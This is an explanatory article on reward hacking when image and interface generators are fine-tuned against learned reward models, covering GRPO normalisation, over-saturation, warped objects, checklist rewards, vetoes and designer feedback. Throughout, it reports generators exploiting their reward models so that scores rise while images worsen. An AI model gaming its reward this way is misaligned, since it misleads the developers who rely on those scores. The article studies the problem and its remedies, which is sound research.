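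Suppose four images score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303. Their mean is 0.3015 and their standard deviation is about 0.0011. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four images that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 get the same advantages, so the tiny score differences in the first group affect the generator's training as strongly as the large ones in the second. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage.

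Reward models do produce score gaps this small, and sometimes the worse image gets the higher score. For the prompt "a wooden table and a fabric hat", Hong and colleagues show a clean image that HPSv2 scored at 0.2878 and one with visible defects that it scored at 0.2893. If those two images formed a group, the defective one would have an advantage of +1 and the clean one −1, the same as if the gap were a thousand times larger.

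Random differences would do limited harm, because they push the generator one way in one group and another way in the next. A consistent bias is worse, because it can push the generator in the same direction in thousands of groups. For example, if a reward model adds 0.001 for stronger colour, and the images in a group otherwise score about the same, colour will determine which of them the generator learns from.

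### A score that rose while the pictures collapsed

Wang and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator from Black Forest Labs, on 5,000 prompts, with eight images generated for each. When HPSv2 supplied the reward, the score kept rising, but at about step 160 the images became severely over-saturated. When they repeated the experiment with UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained to score images, the score also rose while the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

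HPSv2's scores within a group were closer together than UnifiedReward's, and the run trained on HPSv2 failed earlier, as the explanation predicts. But this compares only two reward models, and they differ in many ways besides the spread of their scores.

A developer who relied on other automatic measures of quality would have concluded that training had worked. Wang and colleagues scored the trained generators with PickScore, ImageReward and LAION's aesthetic score, none of which they had used in training. The generator trained on HPSv2 beat the original on all three, although the researchers describe its images as over-saturated.

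Training on HPSv2 lowered the generator's overall score on a test of how well images followed their prompts, from 61.3% to 58.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 600 prompts with specific points to check, such as whether a character is standing on one leg, and then marked the images on each point. The largest fall was in matching the requested style, from 83.9% to 75.2%, as one would expect if the generator were imposing one look on everything.

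### Comparing images in pairs

Wang and colleagues address this problem by replacing each score with a win rate. A pairwise reward model compares every image in the group with every other, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. A group of eight images requires 28 comparisons. The extra comparisons raised the time spent computing rewards from three seconds per training step to seven.

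In the images the researchers show, the remedy avoided both the over-saturation and the darkness. It also raised the share of prompt points satisfied to 69.5%, compared with 63.6% for training on UnifiedReward's scores. The biggest gains were in legible text and logical relationships. When the researchers reversed 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random, the share fell only to 67.9%.

It is less clear why the remedy works. The researchers credit the wider spread of win rates, which range from 0 to 1 while the raw scores are close together. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation in either case, which removes any difference in spread. Converting evenly spaced scores into win rates therefore leaves the advantages unchanged. Four images with win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as in the example above.

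Converting scores to win rates matters when one image stands out. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above seven similar ones can have an advantage of up to 2.65 under ordinary scoring. With win rates, its advantage can't exceed 1.53, however large its lead. If an image scores very high because it exploits the reward model, win rates limit how much the generator learns from it.

One experiment tested the change of method without the change of reward model. The researchers kept UnifiedReward's scores but converted them into win rates, so that an image won a comparison if it had the higher score. The drift towards darkness became much weaker, but the share of prompt points satisfied rose only from 63.6% to 64.3%. Most of the improvement in following prompts therefore came with the new pairwise reward model. The evidence that win rates prevent visual drift is mainly sample images.

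People had a small part in this evaluation. Five annotators answered 400 yes/no questions of the kind given to the judge model, Gemini, about whether an image contained what the prompt had asked for. Gemini matched their majority answer 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 92% of the time. The study's figures for visual quality all come from other reward models.

### Different rewards, different faults

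Hong and colleagues compared what different rewards do to the same generator. They used Janus-Pro, an open model that can both interpret and generate images, in versions with one billion and seven billion parameters. They trained it in four ways:

- on HPSv2, to represent human preference;
- on Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present;
- on ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt;
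- on HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together.

Training on HPSv2 produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colour, and made the generator worse at placing objects where the prompt specified. The researchers plotted only the first 1,200 steps of that run because its measurements began to collapse soon afterwards. The detector and ORM instead led to plain scenes with one object in the middle, which are easy to check but less varied, and scores for visual appeal fell.

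All four runs produced structural defects, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The scores that the researchers tested can do little to prevent these defects. On their 202 pairs of clean and defective images, ImageReward did best of the existing models, scoring the clean image higher in 133 pairs. LAION's aesthetic score was higher for the clean image in only 84 pairs, fewer than the 101 expected by chance. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, because an object detector can find a racket in both images even if one racket is bent.

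Hong and colleagues responded with ArtifactReward, which needs only about 200 labelled images. It scores a picture by the probability that an open vision-language model assigns to "no" when asked whether the picture contains unrealistic artefacts. An automatic procedure improved the question by trying it on labelled examples and rewriting it after mistakes. One resulting version instructs the model to look for irregular lighting and badly blended objects, and to ignore deliberate surrealism. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs.

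Adding it to the training reward reduced the visible defects. The researchers then had GPT-4o grade images on a public set of prompts, with these results for the larger version of Janus-Pro:

| Training | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.582 |

Training on HPSv2 alone made the images less realistic, yet GPT-4o graded them as considerably more beautiful. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism above its original level but removed most of the aesthetic gain. Hong and colleagues consider this an expected result of toning down exaggerated colour. If they are right, GPT-4o's aesthetic grades, like HPSv2's scores, are too high for saturated images. If people do prefer the vivid images, adding ArtifactReward made the images more realistic but less attractive. Having people vote on the two sets could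 settle this, but the published grades come from models.

Liu and colleagues found two further faults in 2026, neither involving deformity. They built a reward model from about 800,000 of the comparisons behind HPSv3. To save computation, the reward model scores the compressed representation that the generator works on rather than the finished picture. They then used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a faster version of Flow-GRPO.

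Late in training, at step 780 in the researchers' examples, the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any. It had also drifted towards anime and illustration whenever the prompt didn't ask for realism. The researchers noticed that their reward model tended to give higher scores to images with people in them, much as LAION's score tended to be higher for pictures of women. They also report that their model scored attractive images above less attractive ones that followed the prompt more closely.

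Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, report faults with another training method. Because the reward model is a function of the image, they can calculate which small changes to the generator would raise the score. This method doesn't compare groups of images, so the flaw in GRPO's normalisation cannot explain its failures. Training on HPSv2 also led to over-saturation with this method, which suggests that much of the fault lies in the score itself.

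| Reward in training | What happened to the images | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Over-saturated colour | Wang and colleagues; Hong and colleagues; Ba and colleagues |
| HPSv2 | Harsh sharpening and vertical stripes | Ba and colleagues |
| UnifiedReward | Unnatural darkness | Wang and colleagues |
| Grounding DINO or ORM | Plain scenes, central objects, less variety | Hong and colleagues |
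| HPSv2, Grounding DINO or ORM | Warped objects, duplicated limbs, merged bodies | Hong and colleagues |
| CLIP, as a measure of match to the prompt | Pixelated texture, blur and lost detail | Ba and colleagues |
| HP, a preference model | Artefacts along edges, over-saturated colour transitions | Ba and colleagues |
| ICT, a model of match to the prompt | Over-smooth transitions, little depth | Ba and colleagues |
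| Liu and colleagues' reward model | Unrequested people, drift to anime | Liu and colleagues |

Most of these faults look like exploitation of the reward model, since raters are unlikely to have often preferred images with a third arm or a vertical stripe across a landscape. The unrequested people and the anime are harder to classify. Raters may well have preferred images with faces in them, or illustrations to mediocre photographs. If so, the reward model learned their taste correctly and the generator applied it where it didn't belong. Saturation could be a mixture of the two, if raters liked somewhat richer colour and the reward model extended that preference far beyond anything they saw.

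New votes on images from different stages of training could help separate these explanations, but Liu and colleagues relied on PickScore instead. PickScore rose along with the trained score at first, then stalled or fell, so it eventually signalled a problem, unlike the outside scores in Wang and colleagues' HPSv2 run.

### What the usual remedies prevent

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the images collapse. This can preserve the early gains and only requires someone to monitor the training, but it is hard to know when to stop. Serious trouble with HPSv2 appeared at about step 160 for Wang and colleagues, at step 200 for Ba and colleagues, and after step 1,200 for Hong and colleagues. The generators, training methods and amounts of work per step all differed, so a developer can't reuse a stopping point from someone else's experiment. Stopping early also does little about slow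 changes, such as the darkening seen with UnifiedReward, which have no obvious moment of collapse. Ba and colleagues object that it doesn't fix the cause, so the same failure will recur if training resumes.

Liu and colleagues found that the penalty for drift, together with clipping, delayed reward hacking in Flow-GRPO. When they trained by following the slope of the reward, also continuing to train on ordinary images had a similar effect. A delay is to be expected because the penalty depends only on how far the generator has moved, so it restrains a useful improvement as much as a drift into anime.

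GRPO's normalisation can also weaken the penalty for drifting. In Lambert's solution for the best generator, a score's effect depends on its size relative to β, which sets the strength of that penalty. GRPO first divides the scores by their standard deviation. In the worked example, dividing by 0.0011 instead of 0.11 makes each difference in score count a hundred times as much against the same penalty. If a developer chose β for widely spread scores, the penalty would barely restrain the generator when the images in a group are nearly identical.

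The third common remedy is to train on several rewards at once, in the hope that one will fall when the generator exploits another. This offers little protection against a fault that none of the rewards can detect. Hong and colleagues combined HPSv2 with Grounding DINO and got steadier training than with either reward alone, but the images were still over-saturated and had structural defects. Wang and colleagues added CLIP to HPSv2, which reduced the over-saturation but did not remove it.

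Training a generator to raise one reward can also lower others. When Ba and colleagues trained only on CLIP, the generator's CLIP score had risen by 7.3% after 400 steps, but its HPSv2 score had fallen by 2.8% and its HP score by 4.4%. If developers add such scores together, a large gain on one can hide a loss on another. Ba and colleagues therefore count how often a trained generator's image beats the original generator's image for the same prompt on all four of their rewards. Training on HP alone achieved this for 13.7% of prompts. Training on a weighted sum of all four achieved it for at most 13.4% across the four sets of weights they tried.

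When a preference score adds up several qualities, strong colour can compensate for a missing leg. This is a reason to add vetoes and checklists, as Arena did for its image training in 2026, or to have a model apply written criteria, as in Anthropic's web design experiment.

### Setting a limit for each prompt

Ba and colleagues attribute much of the problem to differences between prompts in how high a good image can score. A sunlit portrait may reach a score that no faithful picture of a foggy car park can. Existing methods give both prompts the same very high target, so once the car park image is as good as it can be while staying faithful to the prompt, the generator can raise its score further only by exploiting the reward model.

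Their mathematical argument focuses on the common target, a constant from which these methods subtract the reward. The constant cannot be the cause of the problem, because changing it does not alter the direction of training. The underlying point still holds, because such an objective has no criterion for when a particular picture is finished.

Before training, the generator makes 50 images for each prompt, and the researchers score them with all four rewards. They keep an image if no other image for that prompt scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. These images form the Pareto frontier. Training then moves the scores of weaker images towards those on the frontier, so each prompt has a target the generator is known to be able to reach.

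The researchers also drop rewards that start to damage the images. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compares sample images with examples of the damage each reward is known to cause. If it finds a match, the researchers remove that reward and return to an earlier version of the generator. In their main run, they removed HPSv2 after it produced stripes and over-saturation at step 200, and resumed from step 100. They removed CLIP at step 600 because of pixelation and resumed from step 500. The last stage used only ICT and HP, and raised the targets as the generator produced better images.

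GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test images, but it works from a list of known kinds of damage, so it could miss a new kind. In the researchers' tests, ICT and HP matched human choices 88% of the time, against 73% for HPSv2 and 60% for CLIP. Choosing which rewards to trust based on these results requires some caution, because several of the researchers had built ICT and HP, as well as one of the two datasets in the comparison.

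With this method, the trained generator's images beat the original's on all four rewards for 17.1% of prompts, compared with 13.7% for HP alone. For about five prompts in six, at least one score still failed to improve. On CLIP, the trained generator scored below the original more often than above it.

This study, unlike the other three, had people compare the finished images. Ten annotators looked at results for 300 prompts, with the two images in random order, and judged how well each image followed the prompt and how appealing it was.

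| Alternative | How often annotators preferred Ba and colleagues' method |
|---|---|
| Original generator, with no preference training | 76.3% |
| Training on HP alone | 61.3% |
| Training on HPSv2 alone | 74.2% |
| Training on a weighted sum of four rewards | 79.6% |

The method won slightly more often against the generator trained on a weighted sum of four rewards than against the original generator. This is indirect evidence that training on the sum may have produced images that people liked no better than the original generator's, since annotators did not compare those two sets of images. Training on HP alone came much closer to the full method, so choosing one good reward may matter more than combining several.

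## Arena's image training in 2026: five million votes combined with checklists

In October 2026, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Arena Intelligence, the company that runs the Arena comparison site, published a training recipe meant to stop image generators from producing more beautiful images that follow the user's request less closely. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about five million votes by Arena's users, then added checklists that a judge model applies to every image. Two open-weight generators trained with the recipe rose on Arena's own leaderboard.

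### What the votes miss

The researchers used votes cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 models. They first removed careless voters and poor prompts. Arena had concluded from an analysis of four million image prompts that vague or malformed ones can distort its rankings.

Arena built the reward model on Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model, and fitted it to the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula. During training, it randomly shifted each image's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5% and added faint noise, to make the score less sensitive to such small differences. The model can still learn a preference for much stronger colour if voters have one.

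Arena first trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image generator from Black Forest Labs, on this reward alone. Gemini 3.5 Flash then judged the trained generator's images against the original's on 1,000 prompts from Arena users. The trained version won 50.7% of the comparisons, no better than chance. The reward kept rising during training while the images stopped improving and then got worse. The trained generator also lost more often than it won on following the prompt, and its losses grew as training went on.

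*Arena-T2I Hard*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), suggests why. They tested 11 commercial generators on prompts that averaged about 430 words and contained about 30 details to check. Recraft V4 ranked 29th on Arena's leaderboard but fourth of the 11 on these details, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 ranked 15th on Arena but tenth on the details. One prompt includes a silver cross earring in a woman's left ear, and a user who votes on the overall impression may not check for it.

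### Checking that everything is there

The first checklist tests whether the image contains what the user requested. Before training, Gemini 3 Pro split each of 10,000 prompts into yes/no questions, about 18 per prompt. During training, Qwen3.6-27B answers the prompt's questions about each new image, and the reward is the share answered "yes".

Some checklist questions depend on others. One user asked for a colouring-book page with a symmetrical mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. The checklist for this prompt has 16 questions, including whether there are skulls, whether the skulls are tiny and whether they are part of the mandala. If the judge model finds no skulls, the other two questions count as "no" without being asked. An image that is otherwise perfect then scores 13/16, or 0.81. Without this rule, the judge model might mark the skulls as tiny even when there are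 none. In the June experiments, a generator trained without the rule won 45.8% of comparisons against one trained with it.

The judge model makes few mistakes. In the June paper, its predecessor, Qwen3.5-27B, gave the same answer as a person on 91.9% of 1,810 such questions about 100 images. Nobody audited the questions themselves, so a prompt badly split into questions could reward the wrong thing throughout training.

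When the researchers trained FLUX.2-dev on this checklist alone, it won 36.6% of comparisons with the original model, and its images lost detail. Adding the preference reward raised the figure to 58.9%. In the June paper, the researchers also tried replacing the preference reward with a second checklist of questions about beauty. This did slightly worse and took about ten times as much computation, which is some evidence that votes are the better source for taste and checklists for content.

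### Penalising additions only where they are unwelcome

A generator rewarded for including things tends to include too much. For example, one prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator trained on the preference reward and the first checklist also put a solid wooden horse on the table, presumably because a solid horse is easy to recognise.

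The second checklist therefore penalises additions. For the mandala, its questions are whether the background is plain white, whether the page still looks like a colouring book rather than a photograph, and whether the image is free of prominent objects that are not in the prompt. The reward is again the share of "yes" answers.

When the checklist reward was applied to every prompt, the generator also removed harmless background detail, and in one example it reduced the background to a flat white field. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style would probably not object to flowers or a woman walking along it.

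They dealt with this by having Gemini 3.1 Pro label each prompt according to how much freedom it leaves:

- A strict prompt specifies the picture closely, such as a pixel-art spaceship seen from above with no background.
- An open prompt invites embellishment, such as "cat in red moccasins".
- A neutral prompt is in between, such as a scene of Seattle in the style of the children's illustrator Richard Scarry that includes the Space Needle, a ferry and Pike Place Market.

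The penalty for additions applies only to strict prompts, 3,140 of the roughly 10,000. With this rule, the trained generator beat the original in 64.2% of comparisons, up from 60.5% without it. When the researchers used PickScore instead of their own reward model, the rule raised the figure from 52.0% to 58.1%.

Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts as strict or not without seeing Gemini's answers, and they agreed with Gemini on 89.5% of them. They thought 20 of the 120 prompts that Gemini labelled strict were not, so about one in six would have led to a penalty that the prompt's wording didn't justify.

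### Adding up the rewards

The three rewards have different scales, so the researchers normalise each one across a batch of 1,152 images (24 for each of 48 prompts). A preference reward of +1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above the batch average. The total for an image is

R = preference + presence + g × additions

where g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest. All three rewards have equal weight, and the researchers did not tune this. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, also divide the work, with reward models that cover match to the prompt, aesthetics and the fidelity of portraits.

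Training then compares each image's total with the average for the 24 images made from the same prompt, as group-relative training does. But it divides the difference by the standard deviation of the whole batch, not of the 24 images. If all 24 have nearly the same reward, the differences stay small, which should largely prevent illusory advantages.

### Two exploits and a veto

After this first stage, the researchers audited 205 of the generator's failures and found two recurring exploits. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, such as meaningless letters on a napkin, and it drifted towards photorealism. For example, when asked for a picture in the style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish illustrator of children's books, the trained generator produced something close to a photograph, while the original generator had kept the illustrated style.

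Arena built separate detectors for garbled text and unwanted photorealism. To detect garbled text, the judge model answers a fixed question about a single image. Photorealism is harder to judge from one image, so the judge model compares the new image with one that the original generator made from the same prompt, and picks the more photographic one. It compares each pair in both orders. This detector is active only when the prompt calls for a style other than photography.

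The obvious next step would be to add a reward for passing the detectors. The researchers instead use them as a veto on the preference reward:

new preference reward = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the normalised preference reward, and v is 1 if a detector has found an exploit and 0 otherwise.

| Preference reward before the veto | No exploit found | Exploit found |
|---|---|---|
| +1.2 | +1.2 | 0 |
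| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

An image with garbled text gets no credit for being attractive, so garbled text lowers the score of an attractive image but doesn't change the already low score of an unattractive one.

Avoiding the exploit adds no reward, because the generator would learn to pursue any reward given for it. Suppose passing a detector added 1 to the reward and failing subtracted 1. A dull, clean image with a preference reward of −0.5 would rise to +0.5, while an attractive image with garbled text would fall from +1.2 to +0.2. The generator could then raise its reward by producing dull images that pass. Under the veto, the dull image stays at −0.5, and only an image that people are predicted to like and that shows no known exploit can receive a preference reward above zero.

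The veto worked much better than adding detector results to the reward. The generator trained with the veto won 63.5% of comparisons with the original, against 52.6% for the additive version. With PickScore as the preference reward, the veto version won 57.1%, but the additive version won only 41.9%, so training had made the generator worse.

The veto is mild, however. In the example, the garbled image ends at 0, still above the dull, clean one at −0.5, and it keeps any reward from the checklists. Because training compares images within a group, cutting the garbled image's score from +1.2 to 0 also slightly helps the other 23, clean or not, by lowering the group's average by 0.05.

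### Averaging two trained models

The generator trained with vetoes won 63.5% of comparisons, no better than the 64.2% won by the one trained without them. But they failed on mostly different prompts. Out of 1,000 prompts, the generator trained without vetoes clearly lost to the original on 204 and the one trained with them on 234, with only 92 in common. Clean text accounted for 3% of wins without vetoes and 9% with them.

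The researchers combined the two models by averaging their weights. For each model, they had frozen the original generator's weights and trained a set of adjustments to add to them. The final model uses the mean of the two sets, which requires no further training and leaves only one generator to run.

| Training | Wins against the original, judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Wins against the original, judged by GPT-5.4 |
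|---|---|---|
| Preference reward alone | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Preference and presence | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Preference, presence and gated penalty for additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same with vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Averaging might help only because it smooths out accidents of training. To check this, the researchers averaged two checkpoints from the same run, which gave 64.4%. The gap between that and 66.0% is within the margin of error, but with PickScore the gap was much wider, 56.1% against 62.6%. Combining models trained on different rewards therefore seems to help beyond smoothing out those accidents.

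### Whether more votes help

The researchers also saved versions of their reward model during its training and used each one in the first stage of the recipe.

| Vote pairs seen by the reward model | Trained generator's wins against the original |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2% |

The first tenfold increase in votes added 7 points, the next fivefold increase added almost nothing, and the last increase, about elevenfold, added about 3. The 95% confidence interval for the final result runs from 61.7% to 66.6%, so only the first gain is well beyond chance.

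The results above use Gemini as the judge, and those from GPT-5.4 cast doubt on the value of the extra votes. PickScore was trained on about half a million votes. With Gemini as judge, the full recipe scored 66.0% using Arena's reward model and 62.6% using PickScore. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it scored higher using PickScore, by 62.3% to 57.2%, and those two confidence intervals do not overlap. With either judge, the full recipe beats both the original generator and training on preference alone, so the evidence is stronger for combining rewards than for collecting five million votes.

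### A second generator

Ideogram 4, a smaller generator with 9.3 billion parameters, is known for accurate lettering. Training made its lettering less accurate, so the researchers added another reward in every run. A vision-language model transcribes the text in the image without being given the prompt, and the reward depends on how closely the transcription matches the requested words.

Even with this protection, training on Arena's preference reward alone made the generator much worse. It won only 26.6% of comparisons with the original, and 33.4% when PickScore supplied the reward. Adding the presence checklist to Arena's reward model raised the win rate to 40.1%, and adding the gated penalty for additions raised it to 55.3%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the win rates were 28.5% for the preference reward alone, 57.9% with the checklist, and 62.3% with the checklist and penalty. Whether the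 generator needed the penalty to improve on the original therefore depends on the judge model.

Ideogram 4 was the stronger generator before training, so training may have had more room to make it worse. The researchers saw no clear exploits after the first stage, so they did not train a version with vetoes.

### What Arena's users thought

The researchers then entered the trained generators in live, blind comparisons on Arena. FLUX.2-dev scored 1132.8 before training, 1190.3 after the first stage and 1202 in its final, averaged form. With that 69-point lead, the final version would be expected to win about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. Microsoft reported a similar gain of 79 points from one version of its image generator to the next (Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026)).

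The starting score has a margin of error of 14 points and the final score has one of 13. If the errors are independent, the real gain is probably between 50 and 88 points, which means the trained generator would win 57% to 62% of comparisons with the original. The gain also depends on the baseline. Arena's public leaderboard of 5 June (2026) gives 1150 to a Black Forest Labs model that appears to be FLUX.2-dev, and WaveSpeed's *LM Arena Text-to-Image Rankings 2026* (2026) lists FLUX.2-dev at 1149 on an earlier leaderboard. Measured from 1150, the gain is 52 points, or a win rate of about 57%. The researchers' comparison is fairer because they reran the original generator under the same settings as the trained one, but the public score comes from far more votes than a new entry usually has.

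Ideogram 4 rose from 1204 to 1223.5, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. This put it above every open model on the leaderboard of 4 September. It may since have lost that lead to Qwen-Image-2.1, which joined on 22 September, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), and which Arena (2026) listed as the best open model for art by 29 November. The changelog's additions from late April to 26 October include neither of the generators that the researchers trained, so the public can't follow their scores as votes accumulate.

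### Testing the claim

The researchers trained each version once, from a single random seed. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs, so differences of a point or two between versions mean little. For each run they reported the best of five checkpoints, chosen on the same 1,000 prompts used for the results, which tends to inflate every figure. The main result held, but was smaller, when they tested the chosen checkpoints on 791 prompts from a separate public benchmark, where the final model won 60.1% of comparisons and the additive version of the detectors won 46.7%.

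Gemini models filtered the training prompts, wrote the checklists, expanded the test prompts and judged the images. A generator trained to satisfy Gemini's checklists could have an advantage with a Gemini judge. GPT-5.4's lower figure for the final model, 57.2%, is consistent with that. In the June paper, people checked the Gemini judge on a different generator. Their 1,899 votes favoured the combined reward in all six comparisons in which Gemini had favoured it.

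The detectors only cover exploits that the researchers had already found. If training with vetoes produced a third exploit, nothing in the reward would stop it until someone audited the new failures and wrote another question. The audit may also have missed exploits. Its 205 failures are close in number to the 204 prompts on which Gemini, the judge model, preferred the original generator. If they are essentially the same cases, the researchers audited only images that Gemini had already judged worse than the original generator's, and would have missed any exploit that Gemini judged to be an improvement.

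Arena's users supplied both the votes that trained the reward model and the votes that raised the score. The company also has a stake in the outcome. Arena (2026) reports an annualised run rate of $100 million and credits its users, who have cast more than 82 million votes.

The live test still has some value because its score comes from people's new votes on new images, not from Arena's reward model. Arena already uses such models to estimate the scores of newly released systems before enough people have voted, and reports a rank correlation above 0.98 with the live results. The estimates may not be as accurate for a generator trained to maximize the reward model's score. In the preference-only runs, the reward rose while the images got worse. The human votes make it unlikely that the full recipe has the same problem.

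These results don't show that the images are better by any standard other than the voters' own. If polished lighting wins over Arena's users at first glance, the reward model will learn to favour it, the generator will produce it and the same users will vote for it again. The first-stage generator gives some reason for concern, because it gained 57 of the 69 points even though the researchers had found garbled text and misplaced photorealism in its images. The final version added about 12, which is less than the margin of error. The faults may have been rare, or the voters may not have minded them much. A blind comparison of the two versions by illustrators could help settle the question, but the published comparisons come from Arena's users and from judge models.

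## Apple's interface study: designers who comment, sketch and edit

Designers at work give feedback by writing comments, circling the part of a screen that bothers them, or opening the file and fixing it. They seldom just pick one image over another, as Arena's voters had to. Researchers at Apple tested whether the feedback designers usually give produces better training data than votes, in a study released in September 2025 and presented in April 2026 at CHI, a major conference on human–computer interaction.

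Qwen2.5-Coder, an open code model with 32 billion parameters, generated the screens. It turned a short description of an app screen into HTML, the code that a browser displays as a page. Its instructions were to produce a finished mock-up with realistic placeholder content and no JavaScript, the language that makes a page respond to clicks. The model produced 32 candidates per description, and the designers saw only the top eight, which filtered out most of the screens with obvious flaws.

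### Four ways to judge a screen

The 21 designers all worked at Apple and had between two and more than 30 years of experience. Each spent 10.5 minutes on each of four kinds of feedback, in random order, so every kind received the same total of about three hours and 40 minutes.

| Method | What the designer did | Yield | Average time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Chose the better of two screens | 1,063 pairs | 12 seconds |
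| Commenting | Wrote a list of criticisms of one screen | 152 screens | 87 seconds |
| Sketching | Marked boxes or points on a screen and attached a remark to each | 181 screens | 73 seconds |
| Editing | Changed the screen in Sketch, a design program | 64 screens | 3 minutes 27 seconds |

Sketching was faster than commenting because a designer who has drawn a box around a button doesn't have to describe where it is. The remarks designers made with sketches averaged 42 characters, compared with 87 for comments, and there were more of them per screen. They were also more concrete. A typical one was "make this text larger", while a typical comment was that the screen had poor information hierarchy, meaning that the layout didn't show what mattered most.

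The designers estimated that they spent 33% of their working time on tasks like editing, 26% each on commenting and sketching, and 9% on anything like ranking, which is the activity preference training mostly relies on.

### How feedback becomes a preference pair

To train their reward models, the researchers converted all four kinds of feedback into preference pairs:

- A ranking is already a pair.
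- For comments, they gave Qwen2.5-Coder the original code and the designer's criticisms and told it to make the changes. The new screen became the preferred one and the original the rejected one.
- For sketches, they did the same, but first matched each box to the piece of code that drew that part of the screen. The model then received each remark together with the code it referred to.
- For edits, the designer's own version became the preferred screen and the original the rejected one.

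A ranking records which of two generated screens a designer prefers. Both may be poor, and the preferred one may share the other's worst fault. If two checkout pages both make the total price hard to find, a designer can't point that out by ranking them. A designer who edits one of the pages can make the total prominent and leave almost everything else unchanged, so the screenshots from before and after the edit isolate the fault. The generator might also have almost never produced the edited page on its own.

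Differences in taste also cause fewer problems when designers edit than when they vote. The Apple researchers imagine one designer who highlights the total with colour and another who moves it into a space of its own. Both edits give usable training pairs, because each edited page improves on the original, and the two pairs don't contradict each other. If the same designers had to vote between the coloured version and the spacious one, their votes might cancel out. Writers' edits can serve as training data for prose in a similar way.

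### How often other experts agreed

Six members of the research team, all specialists in human–computer interaction, checked the quality of the pairs by choosing the better-designed screen from each pair in a sample. They didn't know which kind of feedback had produced a pair or which screen was labelled better. Across 695 ratings, they agreed with the label on 49.2% of ranked pairs, 57.3% of commented pairs, 63.6% of sketched pairs and 76.1% of edited pairs.

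If the ratings were spread evenly, each method had about 174, which gives a margin of error of six or seven percentage points. The gap between edits and the other methods is then much larger than chance would explain, but the gap between sketches and comments isn't. The true margins are probably wider, because there were only 64 edited screens. The researchers must have rated many of those pairs more than once, and repeat ratings add less information than ratings of new pairs.

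The researchers' choices matched the designers' rankings about as often as chance would predict. Other studies have also found that designers disagree when they rank the same work, and in this study the top-eight filter had removed the easy cases.

But the four figures come from two kinds of comparison. In the ranking condition, a researcher compared two separate attempts at a screen, both of which had passed the filter. In the other three, one screen was a revised version of the other. Those pairs may be easier to judge, because the screens differ in only a few places and one was meant to improve on the other. So the 76.1% for edits doesn't necessarily mean that the designers who edited judged more carefully than those who ranked.

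The researchers could test whether the advantage comes from the kind of pair or the method of judging by having designers vote quickly on pairs of original and edited screens. If the team agreed with those votes about 76% of the time, the kind of pair would explain the advantage. The distinction matters less for training, since a pair with a clear answer is useful however it was made. It matters for cost, because a program can also make clear pairs automatically by damaging good pages.

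The figure for comments was also low because the "improved" versions were only Qwen2.5-Coder's attempts to follow the designers' criticisms. When a designer asks for a better information hierarchy, the model has to choose what to move, and a weak model may choose badly. The Apple researchers expect comments to become more useful as models get better at editing code. Even when designers made the edits themselves, the team did not prefer the designer's version to the original about a quarter of the time.

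### A reward model that looks at screenshots

The researchers based their reward model on UIClip, a 2024 model that scores interface designs. Like LAION's predictor, UIClip builds on CLIP, but it takes a description as well as a picture, and its developers trained it on interfaces to which they had deliberately added flaws. The researchers chose a version that had not been trained on human preferences, so that they could measure any benefit from the designers' feedback separately.

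UIClip converts the screenshot into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of three short texts. One describes a well-designed screen that matches the request, one a poorly designed screen that matches it, and one an empty screen. The comparison uses a weighted combination of the three:

v = v_good − 0.45 · v_poor − 0.05 · v_empty

A screenshot scores highly if its embedding lies close to the first text and far from the other two. The small penalty for emptiness discourages the generator from leaving the screen almost blank to avoid mistakes, though it could also lower the score of a deliberately sparse design. The researchers set the weights by trial and error on a few screens.

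They then trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback. For a pair in which s⁺ is the score of the preferred screen and s⁻ the score of the rejected one, the penalty is

max(0, s⁻ − s⁺ + m)

This is a hinge loss with margin m, here 0.01. If the preferred screen leads by 0.005, the penalty is 0.005. Once it leads by 0.01 or more, the penalty is zero and the pair has no further effect, whereas the Bradley–Terry penalty keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The preprint gives the two scores in the opposite order, as s⁺ − s⁻ + m. This is presumably a misprint, because minimising that expression would train the model to score the rejected screens higher.

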